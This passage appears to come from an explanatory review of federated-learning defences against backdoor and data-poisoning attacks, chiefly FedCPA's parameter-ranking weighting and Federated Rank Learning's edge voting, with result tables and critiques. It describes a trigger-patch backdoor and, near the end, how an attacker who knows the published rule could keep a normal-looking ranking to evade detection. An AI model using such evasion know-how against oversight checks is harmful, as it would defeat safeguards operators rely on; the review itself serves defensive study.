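Suppose three clients submit updates of 0.02, 0.04 and −0.30 for the same parameter. A plain average would change it by −0.08. FedCPA adds up the weighted updates and divides by the number of clients with a weight above zero, which gives 0.03. It ignores how much data each client reports having, so an attacker can't gain influence by overstating that amount.

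The rescaling always gives the lowest-scoring client a weight of zero, even if nobody is attacking. Client 2 had full influence only because the attacker, client 3, looked more unusual. If client 3 were honest and had the same rankings as client 1, client 2 would have the lowest score and the server would discard its update, even though client 2 had done nothing differently.

Han and colleagues' main tests would rarely reveal this drawback. They selected ten of 20 clients at random in each round, and four of the 20 were malicious, so about 96% of rounds included at least one attacker.

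### How well FedCPA works

The backdoor attack adds a 5 × 5 pixel patch to the corner of some training images and labels them with the attacker's chosen class. Han and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples in the malicious clients' data and averaged the results over the last ten of 100 rounds. Attack success is the share of patched test images that the final model assigns to the attacker's class, so lower is better.

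| Dataset, share poisoned | Attack success, no defence | Best rival | FedCPA | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FedCPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 71.0% | 51.4% | 21.9% | 72.1% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 50.9% | 19.0% | 12.5% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 50% | 96.6% | 74.6% | 43.2% | 39.5% | 30.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 80% | 96.1% | 11.4% | 4.8% | 38.8% | 38.7% |
| SVHN, 50% | 22.2% | 20.8% | 20.6% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
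| SVHN, 80% | 22.0% | 20.9% | 20.8% | 92.5% | 93.1% |

FedCPA has the lowest attack success in every row, although the SVHN rows are weak evidence because the attack had almost no effect there even without a defence. The next best defence on CIFAR-10 was the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. Two other defences had an advantage because they received an upper limit on the number of attackers in advance. FedCPA also adds little computation, taking 96 seconds per round compared with 87 for plain averaging.

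The result for TinyImageNet with 50% poisoning is much weaker than its place in the table suggests. Attack success averaged 43.2% over the last ten rounds, with a standard deviation of 44.7 points. That is close to the largest possible for that average, so the backdoor must have worked almost every time in some rounds and almost never in others. Accuracy was also more than nine points lower than with no defence.

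FedCPA did worse at 50% poisoning than at 80% on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the undefended model was also more vulnerable at 50%, so the defence may not be the cause. On TinyImageNet, the attack was equally successful at both levels without a defence, so the difference comes from how well FedCPA defended against it. This fits the concern that a subtler attack disturbs the top and bottom of the ranking less.

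Against attacks that only try to reduce accuracy, FedCPA's advantage over other defences is small. With 80% of the malicious clients' labels randomly changed, it reached 74.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.6% for the best other defence and 69.8% for no defence. When malicious clients sent random noise instead of a trained update, the figures were 74.8%, 74.6% and 32.7%. Some other defences did better than FedCPA on TinyImageNet, by about one percentage point under random noise and by up to 1.4 points when all the malicious clients' labels were random.

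### Which parts of the ranking matter

Han and colleagues removed parts of FedCPA one at a time and repeated the CIFAR-10 backdoor test with 80% poisoning.

| Version | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.5% | 72.3% |
| Without the top set | 18.9% | 70.4% |
| Without the bottom set | 36.8% | 60.5% |
| Without the comparison with the shared model | 24.1% | 68.8% |
| Without the comparison between clients | 20.2% | 65.0% |

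None of the reduced versions clearly beats the trimmed mean's 19.0%. The bottom set matters most, which Han and colleagues take as evidence that poisoning uses previously unused parameters. They may be right, since a patch that never appears in ordinary images could activate neurons that ordinary training leaves mostly idle, and the weights of those neurons would then receive unusually large updates.

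The choice of score therefore matters. A server that ranked parameters by magnitude could lose the half of the signal that FedCPA depends on most, because the bottom of a magnitude ranking is probably its least stable part.

These tests compare the top set with the bottom set, but not with parameters from the middle. FedCPA might work about as well with a random 1% of parameters, or with a correlation over the whole ranking. Comparing FedCPA with those versions would directly test whether the top and bottom parameters are more useful than the rest.

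The size of the two sets also has a large effect:

| Size of each set | Attack success | Accuracy under the backdoor attack | Accuracy with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63.4% | 61.0% | 71.4% |
| 1% | 12.5% | 72.3% | 74.9% |
| 2% | 15.6% | 67.7% | 74.0% |
| 5% | 51.6% | 60.2% | 74.3% |

With no defence, the backdoor succeeded 50.9% of the time. FedCPA gave no protection when it used sets of 5% of the parameters, and with sets of 0.5% the backdoor succeeded more often than with no defence. Han and colleagues suggest that small sets contain too little evidence and that large ones pick up differences between the clients' data.

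The explanation for small sets is hard to accept. Half a percent of a ResNet18 is about 55,000 parameters, and two random sets of that size would share about 275 members, give or take 17, so chance variation in the overlap is tiny. The result could instead reflect instability between training runs, which averages over the last ten rounds don't measure. Either way, the sensitivity to set size is a practical problem, because an operator who doesn't know the attacker's patch can't choose the size by measuring attack success.

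### Voting on rankings

*Every Vote Counts* (Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2023) describes Federated Rank Learning, in which clients send only a ranking, instead of updates that are checked against one. The method builds on edge-popup, which leaves a network's random weights unchanged and learns only which connections (edges) to use.

All clients have the same random weights. In each round, a client trains edge scores on its own data, ranks the edges and sends the ranking to the server. The server adds up each edge's positions across clients and uses the totals to make the new shared ranking. The network uses only the edges ranked above a cutoff.

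Suppose three clients rank four edges, with four points for first place and one for last.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 (A, B, C, D) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Client 2 (A, C, B, D) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Client 3 (D, C, B, A) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

If the network keeps two edges, it keeps A and C. Client 3 tried to replace A with D and failed, because it can give an edge no more than four points. With ordinary averaging, a client can send a number of any size, so a single extreme value can determine the result unless the server limits it.

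But client 3 did have some influence, because B and C had five points each from clients 1 and 2, and client 3 broke the tie. The limit on each client's vote protects edges that honest clients rank clearly above or below the cutoff, but it gives much less protection to edges near the cutoff. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025), an evaluation of ranking-based federated learning, also found that some edges are easier to manipulate than others.

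Voting also works only if honest clients vote for compatible subnetworks. A large random network probably contains many good subnetworks, and combining half of one with half of another may not produce a good one. The shared random weights and the shared ranking at the start of each round make agreement more likely but don't guarantee it.

### Whether honest clients agree

FedCPA and Federated Rank Learning need honest clients to produce similar rankings in the same round, but they don't strictly need the ranking to persist over a whole training run. FedCPA also needs honest clients' rankings to differ from the attackers'.

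Part of that similarity is automatic, because the clients' |update × weight| scores are computed from nearly the same weights. An attacker's scores are too, so this part doesn't help tell honest clients from malicious ones.

Clients' importance rankings may agree less when the clients train more independently. Babakniya and colleagues (2022) found little agreement among the masks that different clients chose in federated training of sparse networks. Outside federated learning, Grosse and Backes found that masks from separate full training runs overlapped only as much as expected by chance, even with the same initial weights. Clients that train for one epoch between comparisons have much less time to diverge, so longer local training could weaken FedCPA's signal.

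Importance rankings also depend on the data. In language models, the top 1% sets overlapped only partly between tasks in Lin and colleagues' study, and very little between types of text in Cherilyn and Safaai's. If one honest client had only code and the rest had articles, comparing top sets could make that client look malicious.

Han and colleagues varied how unequally the classes were divided among the clients, and FedCPA had the lowest attack success throughout. But every client's images came from the same dataset. A client with mostly cats and one with mostly trucks differ less than a client with photographs and one with medical scans, or two clients with different kinds of text. The results therefore support the idea that importance rankings agree between clients with different mixtures of classes, but the experiments didn't test clients with different kinds of data.

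An unusual ranking also doesn't show why a client is unusual. In Han and colleagues' wrong-label attack, malicious clients changed labels at random. Zeng and colleagues gave some clients similarly bad labels to model honest mistakes. The server would receive much the same update in both cases. Reducing the client's influence may be sensible either way, but excluding it as an attacker would be unfair if the mistakes were honest. If the client has correct labels and rare data, even reducing its influence would be a mistake, because the shared model would learn less from the kind of data it most lacks.

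### Later detectors and informed attackers

Later detectors rely less on the ranking itself. In *Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimate importance with Fisher information and use it to weight the parameters when comparing clients' updates. They treat clients whose weighted updates are outliers as likely attackers. FL-OA (August 2026) compares the sizes and directions of updates to the most important parameters.

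Both approaches require parameters to differ in importance and a score that measures the difference, but they don't require the top and bottom of a ranking to be more stable than the middle. They also keep information that FedCPA discards, since a ranking by |update × weight| contains almost no information about an update's direction or overall size. A server that uses FedCPA would need a separate limit on update size, because FedCPA's weighting reduces the influence of updates with unusual rankings but not of unusually large updates.

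Han and colleagues tested FedCPA against attackers who trained on altered data or sent noise, and who couldn't see honest clients' updates. None of these attacks was designed to evade FedCPA. These are reasonable first tests, but FedCPA relies on a published rule, so it also has to work against attackers who know that rule.

Hiding other clients' updates from an attacker gives limited protection, because the more closely honest clients' rankings agree, the more the attacker can learn about a normal ranking by training honestly on its own data. The same agreement that makes FedCPA's signal clearer therefore makes it easier to predict. A stronger evaluation would tell attackers the score, the set size and the weighting formula, then measure how much harm they could do while keeping a normal ranking. It would also include rounds with no attackers, to measure how often the server discards honest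 clients with unusual data.
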